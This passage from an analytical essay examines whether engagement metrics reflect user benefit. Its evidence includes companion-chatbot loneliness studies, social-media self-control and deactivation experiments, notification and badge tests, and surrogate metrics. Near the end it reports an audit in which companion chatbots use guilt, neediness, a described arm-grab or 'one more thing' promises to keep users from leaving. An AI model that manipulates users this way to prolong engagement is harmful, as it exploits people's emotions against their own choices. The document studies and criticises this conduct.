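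### Lonely people and companion chatbots

Researchers can't make a random half of users lonelier, but they can ask people why they use the product, and many say the loneliness came first. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes interviews with 18 people who used AI companions, chatbots that act as a friend or partner. They often said they had turned to the companions during loneliness, grief or a breakup. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) notes that the companion app Replika gained 35% more users during the COVID pandemic. Loneliness may explain that increase, but the pandemic also gave many people more time at home.

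The same Aalto research found more signals of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in Replika users' Reddit posts than in those of comparison groups. Aalto University describes the work as one of the first long-term studies of cause and effect in this area. The interviews suggest why the comparison is difficult. If people start using Replika after a breakup, a fair comparison group must also be going through breakups, and Reddit posts may not show who is.

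Surveys taken at a single point in time have the same difficulty. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied companion users' wellbeing in *The Rise of AI Companions*. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with few social ties who sought emotional support from the chatbots had lower wellbeing. All three causal pictures predict this result.

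### What the four-week ChatGPT trial randomized

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which researchers randomly assigned how people used ChatGPT, but not how much. They asked 981 people to talk to it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person was assigned at random to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to conversations about a set personal topic, a set impersonal topic or anything the person liked. People averaged 5.3 minutes a day, with individual averages from 1 to nearly 28 minutes.

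| Comparison | Did chance decide who was in which group? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voice against text | Yes | At equal daily time, slightly less loneliness and less emotional dependence with voice |
| Personal topics against free choice | Yes | At equal daily time, slightly more loneliness and less emotional dependence with personal topics |
| More daily time against less | No | More loneliness and emotional dependence, less time with other people |
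| End of the trial against the start | No | Slightly less loneliness, and slightly less time with other people |

Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time per day with the chatbot were lonelier at the end of the month, after adjusting for how lonely they were at the start. But participants chose how much time to spend, and the adjustment doesn't fully correct for that. Someone who had a bad third week might have chatted more because of it and also ended the month lonelier. The link was also weak, with a coefficient of 0.03 on a loneliness scale from 1 to 4.

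The change from start to end is also hard to interpret. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so a holiday or a change of season could have caused it instead.

The two randomized comparisons are stronger, though adjusting for daily time weakens them. People with text chatted for 4.35 minutes a day and people with the engaging voice for 6.16, so the voice itself affected how long they chatted. Six minutes a day is typical with the engaging voice, but a text user who chats that long is more eager to chat than most. Comparing users at equal time therefore means comparing different kinds of people. Comparing the full groups without the adjustment would avoid this, but it would measure the combined effect of the voice and the extra minutes.

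### Following people for a year

Researchers can learn more by surveying the same people several times, since a cause has to come before its effect. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their chatbot use went on to become lonelier. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a later loss of connection.

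In *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that people seem more inclined to seek AI companionship as they become lonelier, and that doing so may make the loneliness worse. The study doesn't yet establish this full loop, because a different measure supports each direction. Folk and Dunn also urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion platform Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and more intensive use at that point was associated with lower wellbeing. Multiplying these two links gives an indirect effect of −0.03, meaning that someone whose use was one standard deviation more intensive at the start would be expected to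 score 0.03 standard deviations lower on wellbeing a year later by this route. The indirect effects of using the chatbots for companionship and of telling them personal things were both −0.02. Early use had no significant direct effect on later wellbeing.

The study measured later use and later wellbeing in the same survey, so heavy use could be a cause or a result of low wellbeing. Someone might lose touch with friends in the eighth month, feel worse and start chatting more. The second survey would show heavy use, little time with other people and low wellbeing, just as it would if the chatbot had replaced the friends. Zhang and colleagues found that heavier users spent less time with people in person, and that this accounted for much of the link with wellbeing, but they measured time with people in the second survey too.

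They also repeated the analysis with simulated values for use during the year, made by mixing each person's first and second answers. The link with lower wellbeing remained, but it weakened as they gave the first answer more weight. This would happen if unhappiness were driving recent use, but also if recent use mattered more than use a year earlier.

Many people dropped out, which adds more doubt. People who started with higher wellbeing or used the chatbots more intensively were less likely to return for the second survey. The analysis corrects for differences the first survey recorded, but not for anything that happened to people afterwards.

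The year of data does suggest that people's reasons for using chatbots can change. People who used them more intensively at the start used them more for companionship later. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described them as some form of company rose from 173 to 217. Asking new users why they signed up may therefore reveal little about why they are still there a year later.

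### A companion chatbot against word games

When a study assigns chatbot use at random, loneliness and other needs no longer determine who uses one. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the task had on their relationships. The more vulnerable people in the chatbot group didn't report larger effects on their social lives than the others in that group.

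The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the games group after one week and after two. After one week, the averages on a scale from 1 to 5 were 1.95 for the chatbot group and 1.46 for the games group. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. If the chatbot caused the difference, use can temporarily increase a need, although wanting company may also lead people to call a friend.

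Four weeks after the trial, 40 of the 65 word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had kept playing for at least some time. Only 14 of the 65 chatbot users had kept chatting, so the chatbot was less habit-forming. A company that judged the products by retention would have preferred the games, although the trial found no difference in loneliness.

With fewer than 80 people per group, the trial was likely to detect a difference only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or more. Its result is consistent with no effect, a modest benefit or a modest harm. The participants had also signed up for a paid study, and few of them may have been looking for a companion. People who seek one out because they are lonely may form a habit more easily and gain or lose more from using it.

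### Going online to cope

Compensatory internet use is going online to make up for something missing elsewhere in one's life. In this view, heavy use is a response to a problem, and cutting the use leaves the problem in place. Earlier research summarized by Fang and colleagues suggests that the use can also make the problem worse. Lonely people spend more time on social media, where they compare themselves with others and worry about missing out. This makes them lonelier and leads to more use.

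They also cite a study of online video games that found a different pattern. Players who were intensely involved had better social outcomes than lonely players who played more casually. Some of the intense players may have been there for their friends. Hours of play would then be a poor way to find the people who need help, and a limit on hours would mainly affect people who were doing well.

Distress could also change what people look at, as well as how long they stay. Someone who is worried about a symptom may open one frightening article after another. A recommender trained on clicks would then recommend more of them, whether or not they help. The person will probably stop reading if the articles answer their question, but will keep clicking if the articles only add to the worry, as people kept searching on Bing when the results got worse. A platform could test this by showing fewer frightening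 articles to a random half of such readers, then asking both halves how worried they are a few days later.

### Use driven by need can still relieve it

People take painkillers because they are in pain, and the painkillers still help. Similarly, loneliness and chatbot use could be linked even if the chatbot makes people less lonely.

The best evidence that chatbots can relieve loneliness comes from De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. They first found signs of relief in users' reviews of companion apps, which is weak evidence because people who felt no better may not have written reviews. They then tested the effect directly and found that AI companions reduced loneliness. According to an assessment of the study quoted in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the reduction was about as large as that from interacting with a person.

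This doesn't necessarily contradict the three-week trial, in which the chatbot had no detectable effect on loneliness. A conversation may relieve loneliness for an evening without changing the person's life. An experiment would then find a benefit if it measured loneliness right after a chat, but not if it measured it weeks later. Temporary relief is worth something, but it brings people back more often than a lasting remedy would, so we can't tell from return visits which kind of relief a product provides.

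Use that brings relief can also harm other parts of a person's life. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research in which companions improved users' mental health but could harm their relationships with other people. If so, someone could feel better now but have fewer people to turn to later. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) call the psychological consequences of AI companions "hotly contested". They list less loneliness and fewer suicidal thoughts among the reported benefits, and emotional dependence and less contact with people among the concerns. Some of these effects could occur in the same person.

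### Experiments that could decide

The trial with word games raised use for randomly chosen participants, and experiments that pay people to stop using social media lower it. Both test whether use affects need. An experiment that tests whether need drives use has to change the need by some means other than the product, and none of the loneliness studies described here did that.

One trial could test both whether use affects need and whether need drives use. Researchers would recruit several thousand lonely people and give a random half of them free access to a paid companion chatbot. Separately, they would invite a random half of all participants to a weekly social group. If chatbot access changes loneliness, use affects need. If people in the social group become less lonely and then chat less, need probably drives use. The researchers would have to check that the group's members didn't chat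 less merely because the meetings took up their evenings, for example by offering everyone else an equally long solo activity.

Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,570 people on each side of a comparison. Because each person takes part in both comparisons, roughly 3,140 people would be enough for both. If only half of those with free access used the chatbot, the trial would need about 12,500 people.

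Short questionnaires several times a day would be easier to run. Researchers could combine them with usage logs to see whether loneliness tends to rise before a long chat or after it. But timing can mislead when a third factor affects both loneliness and use. Bad news may make someone feel lonely at once and lead to a long chat the next evening, even if the loneliness didn't cause the chat.

Statistical adjustment doesn't reliably solve this. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora that compared randomized results on advertising with estimates from ordinary usage data. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even though some of the methods used detailed controls or followed the same people over time. Free time may have been the third factor.

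A company can more easily find out whether its own product rewards failure, because it can already assign users to versions at random. It could ask a small sample of users what they came for and, a few days later, whether they got it. If one version leads to more sessions but fewer users getting what they came for, the extra sessions are probably retries. When people use the product for companionship, the company would have to wait longer and ask about their lives outside the app. It would also have to ask people who have stopped using the app, since they may have left because they no longer needed it.

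## Why do people keep using products they would rather use less?

People sometimes stay on an app because the next video tempts them, because opening it has become a habit, or because they fear missing out if they leave. Like loneliness, each of these can raise use without raising benefit. A company that takes all use as a sign of value will overestimate what users get from its product.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

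*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. In the paper's model, the platform's only aim is to make users happy, so any harm comes from misreading what users do.

A user in the model goes through posts or videos one at a time, and two selves respond to each item. The impulsive self responds first. With probability p it wants more, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. After each item, the reflective self has had enough with probability 1 − q. Until then, each item is worth v to it on average, and after that, items are worth nothing to it. With every item, the user also gives up W, the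 value of what they could have done with that time.

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. The impulsive self then adds p/(1 − p) more items on average, and the user gains nothing from these and loses W on each.

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees this and doesn't open the app if the expected benefit is negative.

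Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, so the reflective self wants ten items and gains 0.5 from each. The platform then switches to content that appeals more strongly to the impulsive self.

| Pull (p) | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | User stays away | – | 0 | 0 |

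Sessions get longer as the benefit falls, until the user abruptly stops opening the app. If the platform had instead found content that interested the reflective self for 14 items, with no pull, sessions would also have been 14 items long, but the benefit would have been 7 instead of 1. The platform can't distinguish these two cases from session length alone.

Content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable, so pull isn't always bad. Suppose v rises steadily from 1.5 to 2 as p goes from 0 to 1. The benefit then peaks at about 6.5, when p is 0.55 and sessions last about 11 items. The longest sessions, of nearly 20 items, are again worth nothing.

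Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it either has more pull or holds the user's interest longer but is worth less per item. For example, a repair tutorial that takes twenty videos worth 1.2 each gives a benefit of 4, while one that takes ten videos worth 1.5 each gives 5, even if neither has any pull. Engagement is a good proxy for user benefit when none of the available content has much pull and all of it is worth about the same per item.

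Session length depends on both interest and pull, but the company has ignored pull as a cause. If it raises session length by adding pull, that is a causal failure in the taxonomy of Goodhart failures.

The model leaves out habit and assumes that users know what to expect, so nobody in it loses on average by opening the app. In practice, someone who keeps underestimating how long they will stay could lose.

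### How much use people would choose in advance

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied self-control problems, in which people use a product more than they would have chosen to beforehand. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

A randomly chosen group could set daily limits for each app. The limits took effect the next day, and most of the group couldn't immediately override them. Nobody was paid to set limits, but 78% set ones strict enough to matter and still had them in the final weeks. Access to the limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 for three weeks of access.

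In a separate randomization, some participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Their daily use was 56 minutes lower during that period, 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the following three weeks. This suggests that use is partly habit, since cutting down for a while made it easier to use less later.

People also underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use. This was an error of only about 4%, so most people predicted their use fairly well.

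From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that without self-control problems people would eventually use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day. This is more than the 22-minute reduction from the limits because lower use also weakens the habit over time. The estimate depends on assumptions about how fast habits fade and how demand responds. Participants had chosen to join a study of screen time, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, so a limit option buried in a settings menu would probably have had less effect.

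Participants vary widely around this average. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They also stress that overuse doesn't mean people would be better off without social media. They put the loss from overuse at about $20 billion a year across all American users, while estimates of the value users get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

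If those figures are roughly right, most of the time a platform records is time people would have chosen in advance to spend there. But if a new feature works mainly by making it harder to stop, nearly all of the time it adds could be unwanted, even on a platform that people value highly overall.

### What happens when people leave

Experiments that pay people to leave a platform test whether using it was making them feel better. In a 2020 study described in the policy brief, four weeks without Facebook improved an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. In the screen-time experiment, paying people to cut their use improved wellbeing by the same amount, mainly because they concentrated better and were less distracted. The limits improved it by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

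*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments of this kind, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a randomly chosen 27% of users $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off it for only the first week. Because both groups were offered money to leave, there is less risk that one reported feeling better merely because its members thought they should.

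The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram effect was not statistically significant after correction for the study's many outcomes. By comparison, the average psychological intervention in an analysis of earlier research improved emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations.

People who left Facebook spent most of the freed time on other smartphone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it there. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if people put down their phones. They also included only people willing to leave for $25 a week, which excluded those who valued the platform most or found it hardest to give up.

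On average, then, people had been using platforms that made them feel slightly worse. They weren't necessarily making a mistake. Someone may accept a little more anxiety to keep up with an election or see photos of grandchildren, and the index would measure only the anxiety.

### Paying for a platform to disappear

People can also be right to use a platform and still wish it didn't exist. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,000 US college students said how much they would need to be paid, or would be willing to pay, for different four-week breaks from TikTok and Instagram. The students knew their answers could determine whether they received a real offer. The amounts below are averages for people who used the platform.

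| Who leaves for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| The student, while others at the university are also asked to leave | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| The student and everyone else taking part at the university | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Students valued both platforms by the usual measure (first row), but the average user would have paid to get rid of them for everyone.

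Suppose a student's wellbeing is 10 if nobody uses an app, 4 if everyone else uses it and she doesn't, and 7 if she uses it too. She gains 3 by joining, so she joins, and she would make the same choice after careful thought. Yet she is 3 worse off than if nobody used the app. If the company then makes posts disappear after a day, people who stay away miss more, and her wellbeing without the app might fall from 4 to 2. She would then gain 5 from using the app instead of 3, but her wellbeing would still be 7.

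An A/B test would have trouble detecting this. If the company gives disappearing posts to half of its users, their friends in the other half may also worry about what they are missing. The test would not measure any harm to people who don't use the app.

Some students kept using a platform they wanted switched off. Of these, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason. Only 5% of respondents would have preferred a world without the Maps app, so the students weren't just dissatisfied with apps in general.

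The size of the effect is less certain. When the choice was a four-week break for the whole campus, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked directly about a world without it, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users preferred that world. The order of the platforms reversed between the two questions. Some of the difference may come from asking about a month's break on one campus rather than a world without the platform. College students may also worry more about missing out than older users do.

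### What Twitter users wanted in their feeds

A feed can also show people posts they react to but would rather not see. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* describes an audit of Twitter in February 2023 with 806 users. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. They showed the user these tweets in random order and asked, among other things, whether the user wanted to see more like them.

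Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets from the ranked feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection (by 0.18). The political tweets in the ranked feed expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations) and made readers angrier.

Engagement therefore gave a weak indication of what people wanted overall, but was a poor guide to what they wanted on politics. But the audit doesn't show that temptation was the cause. Some people may reply to an infuriating tweet because they think someone should, and still wish there were fewer such tweets.

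The researchers then picked the ten tweets each person had rated highest. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. So a feed closer to what people said they wanted may also have reinforced what they already believed. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with a larger pool might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome.

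### When behaviour may be the better guide

Stated preferences, meaning what people say they want, can also be unreliable. People may say they want to watch documentaries because they want to be the sort of person who does, or because it sounds better than admitting they watch celebrity gossip. They give up nothing by saying so, whereas watching an hour of gossip videos uses time they could have spent on something else.

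A choice made in advance isn't necessarily wiser than one made in the moment. Someone who sets a 20-minute limit in the morning doesn't yet know how tired they will be in the evening. If they override it, they may be giving in to temptation or responding to something they didn't know in the morning. Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones, but the data can't confirm this.

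People who set limits in the screen-time experiment probably did want to restrict their use. Earlier research found that people sometimes take up commitment tools because they think the experimenter wants them to, or because they misunderstand the offer. But participants in this experiment kept their limits for 12 weeks, probably longer than politeness or confusion would have lasted. Allcott and colleagues also found that those who used limits tended to show signs of poor self-control on other measures.

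To show that behaviour overstates benefit, researchers would need people to make a choice with real consequences, live with it, and still prefer it afterwards. The screen-time limits come close to this, but the Twitter audit doesn't because its answers had no effect on anyone's feed. To show that behaviour is the better guide, researchers would need to find that people drop their limits after trying them, or that their stated wish for less disappears when the answer is private or has consequences. Evidence that people felt worse after cutting down would also support this view. The experiments instead found improvements, but these were too small to show that most people had been choosing badly.

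Each view may be right about different people. In the screen-time study, about 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth.

### Asking before the temptation arrives

To find out what the reflective self prefers, a company can ask users or observe choices they make in advance. Cunningham and colleagues describe a workshop with seven platforms, five of which already use predictions of how users would answer survey questions about individual posts, though these predictions are noisy.

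Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people about a whole session and checking whether satisfaction rises with its length. But satisfaction can rise with length even when making sessions longer through more pull doesn't benefit users. In the example with p = 0.8, sessions of 30 items have an average benefit of 4.4, while sessions of 10 items have an average benefit of −0.3, because people usually stay for the longer sessions when the reflective self is interested. Yet the pull has cut the average benefit from 5 to 1.

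The company could learn more by asking how long people had wanted to stay. In the same example, they wanted 10 items and saw 14, and from the 4 extra items the company can work out that p is 0.8. It shouldn't simply minimize the extra items, since people who never open the app see none. People may also misremember what they wanted, or give the answer that sounds better.

The limits people set on their own future use can help distinguish addictive features from enjoyable ones. The 2026 policy brief proposes that people want to allow themselves more future use if a feature is enjoyable and less if it is addictive. A company could give autoplay to a random half of its users and, a few weeks later, invite everyone to set a limit for the following week. If autoplay raises both use and the limits people choose, they probably value the extra time, but if it raises use and lowers the limits, they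 probably don't.

The company would also have to decide how firm to make the limits. In the screen-time experiment, some people could extend a limit at once, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. A short wait may be enough for an impulse to pass, and someone who still wants to continue afterwards may well have a good reason. Most built-in tools let people override a limit immediately, so the company can learn little from them about what people would choose with a moment to think.

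The limits users set for themselves are most informative about people who know they have a problem. Someone who doesn't notice their own overuse won't set one, and teenagers may not yet have settled views about how much use is good for them. Few people look for such tools on their own. Cunningham and colleagues report that users often make little use of feed controls, although when people do use them, their choices match survey answers well. A company that relied on these choices would learn mainly from its most deliberate users.

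Choices people make individually in advance also can't reveal a collective trap. A student calmly planning her week on Sunday will still choose to use Instagram if all her friends are there, even if she would prefer that nobody used it. The company could learn this only by asking what she wants for everyone, and she can't bring that about by herself.

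## What happens when a company pushes the metric directly?

A causal failure occurs when a company raises use without raising benefit, for example by sending a notification, starting the next video automatically or having a chatbot ask users to stay when they try to leave.

### Where each push enters the chain

When a product helps someone, a return visit comes about through a chain of steps: the person remembers the help, a similar need comes up, they decide to open the app, and the company counts a visit. Visits like this are evidence that earlier ones were worthwhile. Features that push the metric usually act late in this chain, at or after the decision to open the app.

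| Feature | How it adds use | When the extra use may still benefit the person |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Prompts a visit the person wasn't planning | It brings news the person wants, such as a friend's reply |
| Badge, a number on the app's icon | Hints that something is waiting | Something worth seeing is waiting |
| Streak, a count of days used in a row | Makes skipping a day feel like a loss | Daily practice helps, as in learning a language |
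| Autoplay | Removes the decision to continue | The person would have chosen the next video anyway |
| Delayed goodbye | Holds the person after they decide to leave | The chatbot has something useful to add |

Companies often can't tell from their tests whether pushing a metric helped users. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a system that chooses notifications for the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. The system raised daily active users by 0.181% and time in the app by 0.148%. *HGenPush* says part of the design improves users' experience, but the gains it reports are in clicks, viewing and visits.

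*TIM* (2024) describes a system for timing notifications and also checks satisfaction by measuring whether a larger share of users turn notifications off. Daily active users rose by 0.1%, and the increase in the switch-off rate was not statistically significant. But this check misses people who find notifications annoying and ignore them, or who delete the app.

### A notification every seven days

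A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave an example of "metric gaming". A company notices that changes that raised activity at 7 days also tended to raise it at 60 days. A team then raises the 7-day figure by sending a notification every seven days, and the relationship no longer holds.

Suppose in past experiments, every 100 extra users active on day 7 came with 40 extra users on day 60, because the changes had made the product better. The notification brings in 200 extra users on day 7, so the team predicts 80 extra on day 60. If those 200 people tap the notification, look around and leave, the actual increase may be close to zero. The later notifications go out on days 56 and 63, so even the visits they prompt may not fall on day 60.

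McKinley, a software engineer, suggests on his blog that a company count users as retained only if they visit between one and six days after a notification. Someone who opens the app on the day the notification arrives and then stays away doesn't count. The company still needs a comparison group that gets no notification, since some people would have visited anyway.

### Pinterest's badge

Pushing a metric directly sometimes has a lasting effect. Pinterest tested a badge on its app icon for more than a year. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the badge raised daily active users by 7% soon after the test began, but the effect later shrank to 2.5%. A forecast based on the early figure would have correctly predicted an increase but overstated its size almost threefold.

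The Japanese blog post *アプリアイコンにお知らせの数字バッジはつけよう* (2024) quotes a former Pinterest engineer, who reported that the badge also made casual or core users of some people who would otherwise have used Pinterest rarely or not at all. He took this as proof that badges improve long-term retention.

The remaining 2.5% could include people who came back because of the badge, found something they liked and then kept coming on their own. It could also include people who respond to the badge every time they see it and would stop visiting without it. To estimate how many people are in each group, Pinterest could remove the badge for a random half of the people who had it.

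In a Spotify experiment reported in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), personalized podcast recommendations had large effects on what people listened to, but these effects quickly shrank after the experiment ended, and some disappeared. Listeners may still have enjoyed the podcasts, since people can like a recommendation without looking for another. A lasting effect would not prove a benefit either, because it could come from habit. The company would still have to ask people whether the extra visits were worth their time.

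### Busy people and idle people

Pinterest could measure the badge's effect after a year because it ran the experiment that long. Companies usually rely on a surrogate, a short-run measure used to predict a long-run effect. The easiest way to build one is to look through ordinary usage data for behaviour that precedes later use. But differences in users' free time can make a useless surrogate look good.

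Suppose 100 people with plenty of free time each have an 80% chance of opening an app in any given week, and another 100 who are busy each have a 20% chance. A visit this week has no effect on later visits.

| This week | Who they are | Share active in a given week six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 80 idle people, 20 busy people | 68% |
| Not active | 20 idle people, 80 busy people | 32% |

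The company might conclude that using a notification to get someone to visit this week raises the chance of a visit six months later by 36 percentage points. The true effect is zero, because the notification doesn't change how much free time the person has.

Analysts can try to adjust for such differences, but Pandora's 21-month randomized experiment on advertising showed that adjustments can make an estimate worse. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the experiment's results, from almost 35 million listeners, with estimates from ordinary data on 18 million listeners whose advertising Pandora had left unchanged.

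| Method | Fall in listening hours per extra ad per hour | Fall in days of listening |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Comparison adjusted for age, place and past use | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| Comparison based on advertisers' demand for different age groups and regions | 11.5% | 8.9% |

Following the same listeners over time estimated the effect on days of listening fairly well, but overstated the effect on hours about threefold. Goli and colleagues suspect that limits on repeating ads explain much of the error. Someone who listens all day uses up the ads that Pandora may play to them and then hears fewer per hour. This makes advertising look more harmful than it is, because long listening is itself reducing the number of ads per hour.

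In the experiment, each extra ad per hour raised the share of paid subscribers by 0.14 percentage points. In the ordinary data, more ads wrongly appeared to lead fewer people to subscribe, which sounds plausible because a worse free service might put people off Pandora altogether.

The Pandora study tested estimates of the effect of ads and did not test surrogates. But a surrogate built from ordinary data needs the same kind of estimate, in its case of how early use affects later use.

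### When a biased surrogate still helps

Pinterest has used ordinary usage data to choose which behaviour to reward in its rankings. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) found that people typically came back about 2.7 hours sooner after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. They describe this evidence as observational rather than causal. People with more free time could both stay longer and return sooner.

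They also looked for behaviour that came before infrequent users became regular ones. Clicking on more posts than usual was a good sign, but clicking on a larger share of the posts shown was a bad one. The total number of clicks mostly reflected how much people browsed. Saving posts and exploring related ones were good signs whether measured as a total or as a share.

Pinterest then A/B tested rankings that rewarded some of these deeper actions, and Wang and colleagues report gains in engagement and retention. These tests are much better evidence than the original correlations. They still don't show that longer sessions make people return, so Pinterest couldn't expect the same gains from lengthening sessions with autoplay.

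A biased surrogate can be good enough for deciding what to launch. For example, one that overstates every effect threefold still ranks the changes correctly. Two organizations told Sigerson and colleagues that effects on their observational surrogates correlated highly with effects on long-run outcomes. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) chose which subscribers should get a discount using a surrogate based partly on how many articles they read, and compared the results with actual revenue over 18 months. Sigerson and colleagues report that the surrogate and the actual revenue led to similar results, though the comparison had little power to detect a difference.

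### Why one kind of experiment may not predict another

A company can avoid the problem of free time by building its surrogate from past experiments. But workshop participants generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for experiments like the ones it was built from. A surrogate built from notification experiments could be very misleading for a change in ranking, and could become outdated as the notifications changed.

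Suppose that when better ranking raises first-week visits by 1%, visits six months later rise by 0.8%, because people have found more to like. When notifications raise first-week visits by 1%, visits six months later rise by only 0.2%. The company has learned the first relation and uses it to predict the long-term effect of every change, including notifications.

| Proposed change | Rise in first-week visits | Predicted later rise | Actual later rise |
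|---|---|---|---|
| Better ranking | 2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| More notifications | 5% | 4% | 1% |

If it can launch only one of them, it will choose the notifications and lose the larger long-run gain.

At least one participant thought broader measures could work across different kinds of experiment. Sigerson and colleagues suggest grouping experiments by the mechanism they affect. A notification about a friend's reply might then belong with a ranking that shows more posts by friends, but not with a notification that contains no news.

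Companies also tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, and they stop obviously harmful ones especially quickly. Past experiments therefore provide little long-run evidence on the changes that companies most need to be warned about.

### Chatbots that delay a goodbye

A company that runs a companion chatbot can intervene at the moment a user decides to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. They used a language model to write the user's side of short conversations and collected 200 responses to goodbyes from each app.

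Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the responses used tactics such as guilt, neediness or a hint that the user would miss something. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, used none. Real users may encounter these tactics less often than the audit suggests, since many leave without saying goodbye. Across three sets of real conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, though it was higher in longer conversations.

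To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Participants received a randomly assigned reply and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply | Average time people stayed after it |
|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds |
| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds |
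| Objects that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds |
| Says it wants to add one more thing | 98 seconds |

The reply that promised one more thing kept people in the chat about six times as long as the polite reply, a difference of only 82 seconds. In a sample of people who answered one of the five manipulative replies, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and some tried to reassure the chatbot.

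Expected enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. A second experiment with 1,160 people compared the promise of one more thing with a neutral goodbye. Expected enjoyment of continuing averaged about 57 out of 100 in both groups, while curiosity averaged about 68 with the promise and 51 without it. People rated how appealing continuing seemed, so the ratings don't show whether they liked the extra minute itself.

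A company could easily mistake the most effective tactic for an improvement. When other participants read the exchanges, the needy and coercive replies made them more inclined to stop using the app. The promise of one more thing had no significant effect on that inclination, although participants found it more manipulative than a neutral reply. They were reacting to a single imagined conversation, and people may tire of a chatbot that does this every evening.

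### Causal failure or exploitation?

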